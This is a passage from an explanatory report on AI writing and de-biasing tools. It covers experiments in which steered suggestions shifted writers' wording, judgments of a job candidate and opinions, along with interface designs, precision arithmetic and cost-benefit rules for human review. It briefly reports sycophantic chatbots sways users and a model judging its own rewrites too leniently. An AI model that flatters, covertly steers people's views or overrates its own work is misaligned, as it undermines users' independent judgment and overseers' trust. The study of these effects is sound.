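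Writers who rejected a suggestion were not necessarily wrong. The United States has never had a woman as president, so a writer who made the president a man may have been aiming for realism. Baumler and Daumé deliberately leave open what share would be fair. Someone reviewing one suggestion at a time can't see the overall pattern, as with stereotypes in a novel.

Tools that suggest whole sentences may influence writers more than the tool in this experiment did, because its single-word suggestions left the writer more to do. But the participants had no particular story they wanted to tell, which may have made them easier to influence. Those who rated their English as elementary overrode the suggestions less often than everyone else, so a tool may influence reviewers more when they are working in a second language.

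### Suggestions about a job candidate

Liu and colleagues tested whether suggestions can change a writer's judgment of a person as well as the wording. They asked 672 people to read the résumés of two equally qualified graduates, Jennifer and John, applying for a financial analyst job. The participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory.

A writing assistant based on GPT-4o suggested short phrases whenever a participant pressed a key. The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group saw phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis," a second saw phrases about warmth, such as "friendly and approachable," and a third saw neutral ones. Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but never had to use them. Afterwards they rated the candidates, chose one to hire and proposed a salary for each.

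| Suggestions for Jennifer | Would hire Jennifer | People who would prefer working with Jennifer | Average salary, Jennifer | Average salary, John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 44.6% | 126 | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |
| Neutral | 41.5% | 149 | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | 39.7% | 158 | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |

The salary gap was statistically significant in the neutral and warmth groups but not in the competence group, so the researchers conclude that competence phrases eliminated it. That conclusion is probably too strong, because they tested each gap against zero, which doesn't establish that the gaps differ from one another. Compared with the neutral group, Jennifer's average offer rose by only $314 and John's fell by the same amount, so half of the narrowing came from lower offers to John. The gap was also smaller with warmth phrases than with neutral ones,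 which is hard to explain except by chance.

The effects on other judgments were mixed. In the competence group, 98 people chose Jennifer as the person they would trust to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group, but the competence group didn't differ reliably from the neutral group. The competence group rated Jennifer's technical skills slightly higher than the neutral group did, though not quite significantly, and rated her as significantly less warm and less friendly. The differences in who would be hired could easily be due to chance.

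Fewer people in the competence group thought they would enjoy working with Jennifer. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of backlash, a social penalty for women who behave in ways that people expect of men. That may be right, but the assistant could have caused some of the effect directly. When a participant began a critical sentence, the assistant offered a matching criticism, such as "less approachable in group settings" or "less attuned to others' needs" in the competence group. Participants saw their evaluations again while rating the candidates' traits, so some may have found Jennifer cold because they had described her that way in them.

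A follow-up experiment could limit the suggestions to praise, or give John the same competence phrases and criticisms as Jennifer. If people then disliked Jennifer more than John, the evidence for backlash would be much stronger.

The participants accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer and seldom edited them, and about 39% of the words in their evaluations of her came from the assistant. Most didn't realize that it was influencing their descriptions of her. They could reject any phrase, and many would presumably have said that the evaluation was their own opinion. Being able to reject each phrase therefore doesn't ensure that reviewers control the result.

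It's unclear why writers resisted making the president a woman in one experiment but readily described Jennifer as competent in the other. Phrases about competence may have seemed to fit a résumé with good grades and relevant experience, while nothing in the other story gave writers a reason to make the president a woman. Whole phrases may also be more persuasive than single words.

### Whether a model's own bias reaches the writer

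In both experiments, the researchers steered the model deliberately. An ordinary assistant may have biases that nobody intended. In an earlier study, *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such biases in business plan reviews that 231 students wrote in German. Some students wrote without help, and others got suggestions for their next sentence from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A separate group of 52 students in a university class got general writing advice from a simpler program.

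To measure gender bias, the researchers gave each word w a score:

bias(w) = log(P(w | m) / P(w | f))

Here P(w | m) is the probability of finding the word near male terms such as "he," and P(w | f) is the probability of finding it near female ones. The score is 0 if the word is equally likely to appear near either and positive if it is more closely associated with men. The average was 0.065 for students who wrote online without help and between −0.099 and 0.115 for those who used a language model. None of the differences was significant.

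This is reassuring about these assistants, but it doesn't show that writers resist biased suggestions, because the suggestions had no measurable gender bias. The version of GPT-2 in the study associated men's names with careers in its word embeddings, but the sentences it proposed didn't show this bias. Students also had little occasion to write about gender in a business plan involving ski instruction. A plan for a medical practice might have produced different results, since German has separate words for male and female doctors.

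### Opinions that change while people write

Suggestions can also affect what writers argue. Baumler and Daumé describe a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favored one side were more likely to argue for that side than people who wrote without suggestions.

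Later research extends this finding. In a 2024 experiment that Baumler and Daumé also cite, suggestions had more influence when they were a paragraph long. In a 2025 study, an AI assistant led Indian writers to describe their festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which help from a chatbot shifted both the opinions writers expressed in their texts and the opinions they held.

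One explanation is that people come to believe what they have said. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to argue for a position they didn't hold moved toward it afterwards. Someone who accepts a tool's suggestion to replace "illegal aliens" with "undocumented immigrants" every day might similarly come to see the suggested term as the only natural one.

This could seriously weaken review, because a reviewer is supposed to notice when a tool's standard for bias is wrong. If months of accepting the tool's suggestions bring the reviewer's views closer to that standard, the reviewer may reject fewer suggestions, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the tool. A newspaper could check for this by having editors who don't use the tool review a sample of the same passages.

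### Interface choices that may keep judgment active

Researchers have tested several ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, but only some of them on writing:

| Interface choice | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for every decision | Student proposals | People accepted fewer flawed suggestions |
| Separate decisions in place of "accept all" | Student proposals | About as many people accepted everything |
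| Suggestions after a delay or on request | Other decisions made with AI | People used suggestions more critically |
| More alternatives at once | Emails | People relied more on suggestions |
| Reasons for each suggestion | Loans, rental bids and job classification | Mixed |
| General warning about the tool | Advice from a chatbot | Less trust, but no reliable drop in influence |

Asking for written reasons has the best direct evidence, because Tao and colleagues randomly assigned students to review suggestions with or without writing reasons. But many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice," and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one. Writing reasons also took longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time per suggestion was about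 37 seconds with written reasons and 15 seconds without. At that rate, 100 suggestions would take an editor about an hour instead of 25 minutes, so a publisher might ask for reasons only when a change could affect the facts.

Reviewers' choices depend partly on which decision takes more effort. Tao's students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, but Beck and colleagues made some participants type the right figure only when they marked one as wrong. These participants let more errors through than the others. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also changed fewer figures that had been right. Still, a de-biasing tool that requires an explanation only for dismissing a flag will probably push people toward accepting it.

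Having people decide on each suggestion separately doesn't seem to help much on its own. Tao and colleagues gave a third group of students the option to accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% took it, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one.

The research on delayed suggestions that Tao and colleagues cite indirectly supports two other design choices. A tool could show the evidence before any wording, or ask writers to revise the passage themselves before they see a suggestion. In the example of the minister, the tool might highlight "finally admitted" and link to the minister's earlier statements. The editor would read them and write a new sentence, perhaps using "said for the first time", before seeing the model's version, and could then compare the two. However, writers may become attached to their own version even when the model's is better.

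Showing a reviewer several alternatives can increase the tool's influence. Baumler and Daumé cite a 2021 experiment with emails in which people relied more on suggestions when they saw more of them at once, especially if English wasn't their first language. Alternatives that all lean the same way also offer little choice. Liu and colleagues suggest showing neutral phrases next to counter-stereotypical ones. For the sentence about the minister, useful alternatives would be "said," "said after months of denials," and leaving the sentence alone, because an editor can't choose among them without knowing what happened.

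Baumler and Daumé review studies in which explaining an AI's suggestions had mixed effects on people's decisions. In an experiment on rental bids, explanations of a biased AI's suggestions made people's decisions more biased against Black hosts. In an experiment on loans, explanations that revealed the role of gender helped people notice unfairness, but their decisions still became less fair overall. Telling them more about the AI's biases reduced this problem. A reason for a flag is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it. For example, an editor can check "implies that the minister had denied the failure" more easily than "loaded language".

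A general warning is easy to add but may have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt. Tao's students also saw a note that AI can make mistakes, and those who gave no reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

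A publisher can test whether its review works by occasionally adding a suggestion it knows to be bad, such as changing "may cause" to "causes." If editors accept these about as often as good suggestions, their approval adds little protection. The publisher would have to tell editors in advance that such tests occur, and remove any planted error before the article appears.

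## When to keep a person in charge

Human review takes time, so a publisher needs a better reason for it than general caution. The usual reasons concern who should judge bias, whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, who is responsible for the text, and what writers learn. Automatic rewriting also has serious arguments in its favor, and the choice depends partly on numbers a publisher can estimate.

### Arguments for human control

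The disagreement over what counts as bias leads to an argument about who should decide:

1. Reasonable people disagree about whether many passages are biased.
2. When they disagree, the decision belongs to those with the most at stake, usually the author or the community that the text describes.
3. Therefore, software should not make the decision for them.

Ghai favors human control partly because fairness is subjective and depends on context. For much the same reason, Radwan and colleagues want people to be able to contest the output of UnBias-Plus.

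The best argument against having a person approve every change is that people can make the decision once and have software carry it out. If a community has agreed on a new name for itself, its members don't need to approve each sentence where software replaces the old one.

The second premise also doesn't help when the author and the community disagree. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a heritage professional recalled records in which a person called themselves a "Highland traveler," a term that now counts as derogatory. If people from that community wanted the term removed, the archive would have to choose between their wishes and the person's own words. The argument therefore supports letting people set the standard and decide hard cases, but not making them approve each routine change.

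The risk to meaning supports a more demanding conclusion:

1. A rewrite can turn a true statement into a false one.
2. Software that has only the text often can't detect this.
3. A person who knows the facts can.
4. Therefore, such a person should check each rewrite before publication.

Critics can dispute the second and third premises. A developer can give the model the sources, and a reviewer may not know the facts or have time to look them up. The fair comparison is between the model's error rate and that of the people who would do the checking. This objection is fairly strong for an encyclopedia, whose sources are mostly published, but weaker for an interview or a memoir, where the only source may be somebody's memory. In the example of the job applicant, only the people in the room know whether the committee said "bossy."

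A third argument is about responsibility:

1. Whoever publishes a text has to answer for it.
2. Nobody can properly answer for changes they haven't read.
3. Therefore, someone responsible for the text should read the changes before it appears.

Under the EU's AI Act, a publisher must disclose when it uses AI to generate or alter a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July 2026 guidelines that this duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rules have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's page on the guidelines.

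Quickly clicking "accept all" won't qualify a text for the exception. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the law firm William Fry, reviewers must examine the content and check facts, and the public must be able to identify who is responsible. Any substantive change by AI after the editor signs off voids the exception, so a newspaper would have to run its de-biasing software before final approval. The European Commission's press release lists spelling and grammar correction as standard editing, which is exempt. Changing "exposed" to "described" probably isn't exempt, because it changes what the headline asserts.

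The law doesn't require human review, since a publisher can label the text instead. Companies are also responsible for many things that nobody has inspected one by one. A jam manufacturer, for example, tests samples rather than every jar. Responsibility may therefore require only that someone oversees the process, checks that it works and corrects mistakes. For a report that accuses a named person of a crime, that oversight should still include reading every change.

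The last argument concerns the writer:

1. Writers who find and fix biased wording themselves learn to avoid it.
2. Writers learn less if software fixes it for them.
3. What they learn is worth the extra effort.
4. Therefore, writers should revise their own text.

The first two premises are plausible but largely untested. A large review of research on people working with AI, discussed below, found no firm answer on whether people learn or keep their skills. An automatic rewriter could also teach writers if it showed them each change, as a teacher's corrections do. And many texts have no writer left to teach, such as old catalog entries whose authors died long ago.

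The argument for keeping a person in charge is strongest where an organization needs its writers to improve. *Seeing Like an AI* warns that early criticism can discourage newcomers to projects like Wikipedia, so extensive rewrites of their first edits could leave the community with fewer editors in the future.

### The case for automatic changes

Feroz and Kunst point out that professional editors couldn't review everything that thousands of news outlets produce each day. One of the heritage professionals described a similar problem, saying that institutions always get back to "needing an army of catalogers."

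The number of people needed depends on what they have to do. DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project on offensive terms in museum and archive catalogs, gives some idea of the scale. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes software timed on text from five million records, about 690 million characters. At the measured speed, one computer would finish in about ten days, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly four years of full-time work.

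The software later made about 77,000 annotations across 7.9 million records. One person could check them all in about 800 hours at 37 seconds each, the time taken by students who gave written reasons for their decisions. If each annotation needed an hour of archival research, the work would take that person more than 40 years. Volume is therefore a good reason not to have people read or research everything, but a much weaker reason not to have them check what software flags. A publisher can also leave text alone if nobody has time to review a change.

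Automatic changes can also be more consistent than those of human reviewers, who may treat the same word differently within a document. But a consistent tool repeats its mistakes throughout the text, whereas the mistakes of different reviewers may partly cancel out. Consistency is a better argument for word lists than for language models, whose output can vary from one run to the next.

Reviewers may add bias. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from conversations between patients and clinicians. They used a list of 251 stigmatizing terms to compare 66,297 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians finalized at a Californian health system. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. The clinicians removed 4,014 such terms and added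 7,253.

The list is crude. Its most common match was "control," which is often an ordinary medical word, as in "blood pressure control," and it includes "refused," which may accurately describe what a patient did. "Apparently" is harder to dismiss, because it can suggest that the clinician doubted the patient. Clinicians added it 853 times, although it wasn't among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. The study shows that routine review by an expert can leave a text with more suspect wording than before. It doesn't show that clinicians would do badly if told to look for bias, since they were editing the notes for medical use and had no particular instruction to do so.

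Asking the affected community to review text also places a heavy burden on its members, who have to spend hours reading offensive descriptions of themselves. DE-BIAS gave its participants content warnings and let them withdraw at any time. Some received €200 to €300 each, while in other countries the money went to the community as a whole. A publisher can reduce the burden on community members by asking them to help set the standard rather than judge every sentence.

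Finally, a model may become better at the task than the average reviewer. Feroz and Kunst mention that in Kuo's research, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reached 92.5% agreement with human annotators when identifying biased paragraphs, although it was far too lenient when judging its own rewrites.

If the model does a task better than a person, adding the person can make the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. But in experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

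The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in those earlier results, a person working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better at the task, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

These averages cover very different tasks, many of which have a right answer, unlike many decisions about disputed words. A model can be better at those decisions only by a standard that somebody has chosen. A publisher can also hire reviewers who are better than average. Still, the results are a good reason to test whether a reviewer improves the text instead of assuming it.

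### What better models would change

The risk of changing a text's meaning becomes a weaker reason to keep a person in charge as models improve, especially if developers give them the sources. Fewer false flags would also make review less work. But each hour of checking would catch fewer mistakes, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a bad edit for weeks may stop looking for one.

Better models don't weaken the argument from disagreement in the same way. A very good model might predict exactly how conservatives, liberals and members of a small religious minority would each react to a headline, but somebody would still have to decide whose reaction matters most. Publishers would still be responsible for their texts, although they might reasonably read fewer of the changes.

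Better models may even strengthen the argument about learning, because writers can accept a good rewrite without thinking about it, whereas they may learn something from having to repair a clumsy one.

### How many flags are right

A detector can label most sentences correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags as biased, because neutral sentences usually far outnumber biased ones. For example, the older models in *Seeing Like an AI* correctly labeled, on average, 63% of the biased sentences and 53% of the neutral ones.

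Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 sentences through such a detector, and 100 of them are biased. The detector flags 63 of the 100. It also flags 47% of the 900 neutral sentences, which is 423. Of the 486 flags, only 63 are right, or about 13%. As a formula:

share of flags that are right = b · s / (b · s + (1 − b) · (1 − n))

Here b is the share of sentences that are biased, s is the share of biased sentences the detector catches, and n is the share of neutral sentences it clears. An editor who picked sentences at random would be right 10% of the time, so these flags would hardly help.

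Now take a much better, hypothetical detector that catches 90% of biased sentences and clears 95% of neutral ones:

| Detector | Share of sentences biased | Correct flags per 1,000 sentences | False flags per 1,000 sentences | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 1 in 10 | 63 | 423 | 13% |
| Much better detector | 1 in 10 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Much better detector | 1 in 100 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

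If one sentence in ten is biased, an editor who takes 37 seconds per flag would spend less than a minute for each biased sentence found with the better detector, compared with nearly five minutes with the older models. But if only one sentence in 100 is biased, most of the better detector's flags are wrong again. For nine out of ten flags to be right in that case, it would have to leave 99.9% of the neutral sentences unflagged.

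A word list can be more accurate when most of its entries have few innocent uses. About a quarter of the terms in the DE-BIAS list are ambiguous, such as "race," which can also mean a competition. In the project's test, 71% of the flags were right when the software excluded names but didn't use a language model. When a language model also checked the ambiguous terms in context, 87% were right. The researchers chose the test texts to cover the whole list, so the share on real catalogs could be higher or lower. These figures also don't measure how much bias the list misses.

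False flags waste users' time, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues warn that a large number of them would also make users distrust the tool and take real problems less seriously.

### When review pays

Suppose a tool proposes an edit with every flag, and a publisher has to decide whether someone should review the edits or whether to publish them unread. Review pays if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time plus the value of the good edits that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Per flag, that means

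q · r · H > T + (1 − q) · w · G

where q is the chance that an edit is bad, r is the share of bad edits that the reviewer catches, and H is the harm that a bad edit does. T is the cost of the reviewer's time, w is the share of good edits that the reviewer rejects, and G is the value of a good edit.

All the numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| | Novel | Encyclopedia article | Archive of product descriptions |
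|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an edit is bad (q) | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Bad edits caught (r) | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Harm of a bad edit (H) | $50 | $20 | $1 |
| Reviewer's time (T) | $2 | $1.50 | $0.25 |
| Good edits rejected (w) | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Value of a good edit (G) | $10 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Harm prevented per flag | $13.50 | $2.40 | $0.03 |
| Cost of review per flag | $3.40 | $2.10 | $0.27 |

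A novelist who uses automatic rewriting should review the edits before publishing. Many of them would be bad, because a stereotype in a novel may be there on purpose, and the novelist is very good at recognizing when it is. Publishing the edits unread would be worse than not using the software, because on average the good edits would add $7 per flag and the bad ones would do $15 of harm per flag.

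For the encyclopedia, review is barely worth its cost, and whether it is depends on how carefully people do it. The students who only accepted or rejected suggestions caught 35% of the flawed ones. At that rate, review would prevent $1.40 of harm per flag but cost $2.10. A publisher in this position could drop the review or, probably better, improve it.

Reviewing a million edits to product descriptions would cost about $270,000 and prevent $30,000 of harm, but mistakes in a few of those descriptions could be serious. Software that removes unnecessary mentions of gender might change "not safe for pregnant women" to "not safe for some people" on a medicine. If a bad edit to a medicine's description does $100 of harm, each review prevents $3 of harm on average and costs about 27 cents. The company should therefore have a person review edits to medicine descriptions and let the software edit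 descriptions of low-risk products, such as garden chairs, without review.

H is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows how to put a number on the harm from an insult or a false accusation. That harm also often falls on the people the text describes, while the publisher pays for the reviewer, so a publisher that counts only its own costs will review too little.

### Mixed arrangements

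The safest changes to automate are word substitutions that people have agreed on in advance and that work in nearly every sentence. A company might replace "chairman" with "chair" throughout its handbook, except in quotations and in names such as "Chairman Mao." A person should decide what to do with ambiguous words. Europeana, a website that gives access to digital collections from across Europe, advises museums and archives to check whether an ambiguous term is contentious in its context.

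DE-BIAS is a large example of people setting the standard and a machine applying it. The team consulted more than 170 sources and held 12 sessions with over 60 members and allies of the communities concerned, including Jewish, LGBTQIA+ and migrant groups. They produced a list of 687 terms in five languages, each with an explanation of why it may offend. The selection differs by language. "Queer" is included in English because it used to be an insult, but not in Italian, because Italians adopted the word more recently and only in its positive sense.

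A written definition can replace the list when the bias takes many forms. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a paper on medical notes, includes a prompt instructing a model to remove stigmatizing language that blames patients for their condition, casts doubt on what they say or maligns their character, while keeping the notes clinically accurate. Doctors could agree on such definitions without approving each edit, but the rule on doubt needs care. If "claims to have taken the tablets" becomes "took the tablets," the note presents a patient's report as a fact, which could lead to the wrong treatment. "Reports having taken the tablets" would be safer.

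The DE-BIAS software leaves the original description unchanged, and Europeana's website highlights the term and shows the explanation. Many community members preferred this to replacing terms because it keeps evidence of past discrimination and of the people who resisted it. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) recommends the same approach for image collections. A mistaken explanation beside the word "race" is embarrassing but easy to remove, whereas a mistaken rewrite could destroy information. However, this approach can't restore what a description leaves out, such as a relationship between two women that the cataloger chose not to mention.

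A newspaper may need to change the text itself, but it can still make its edits reversible by keeping a public record of the old wording, the new wording and the rule behind each change. Readers could then object, and an editor could undo all the changes made under a bad rule in one step. Undoing a change doesn't help people who have already read the article, so the record is a better safeguard for a catalog than for breaking news.

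Sampling can replace full review when single mistakes do little harm. For DE-BIAS, 145 people, including experts and members of affected communities, judged more than 3,000 of the software's flags, and the team's organizers settled close votes. A company with a million edited product descriptions could have someone check 300 edits chosen at random. If none of them is bad, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its edits are bad. At an invented price of $0.25 per check, this would cost $75. There could still be almost 10,000 bad edits, so the company should check risky products separately. It should also sample text that the software didn't flag, since checking only the flags can't show what the software misses.

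People and models can also divide the work by what each does well. The models in *Seeing Like an AI* were much better at rewriting biased sentences than at finding them, and the researchers suggest having people find the bias and a model draft the rewrite. To save people some of the searching, a model could monitor the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and offer a new wording when somebody complains about bias. English Wikipedia's current rule wouldn't allow editors to publish a model's rewrite of somebody else's text, but a newspaper could use the same method with readers' complaints.

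Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.
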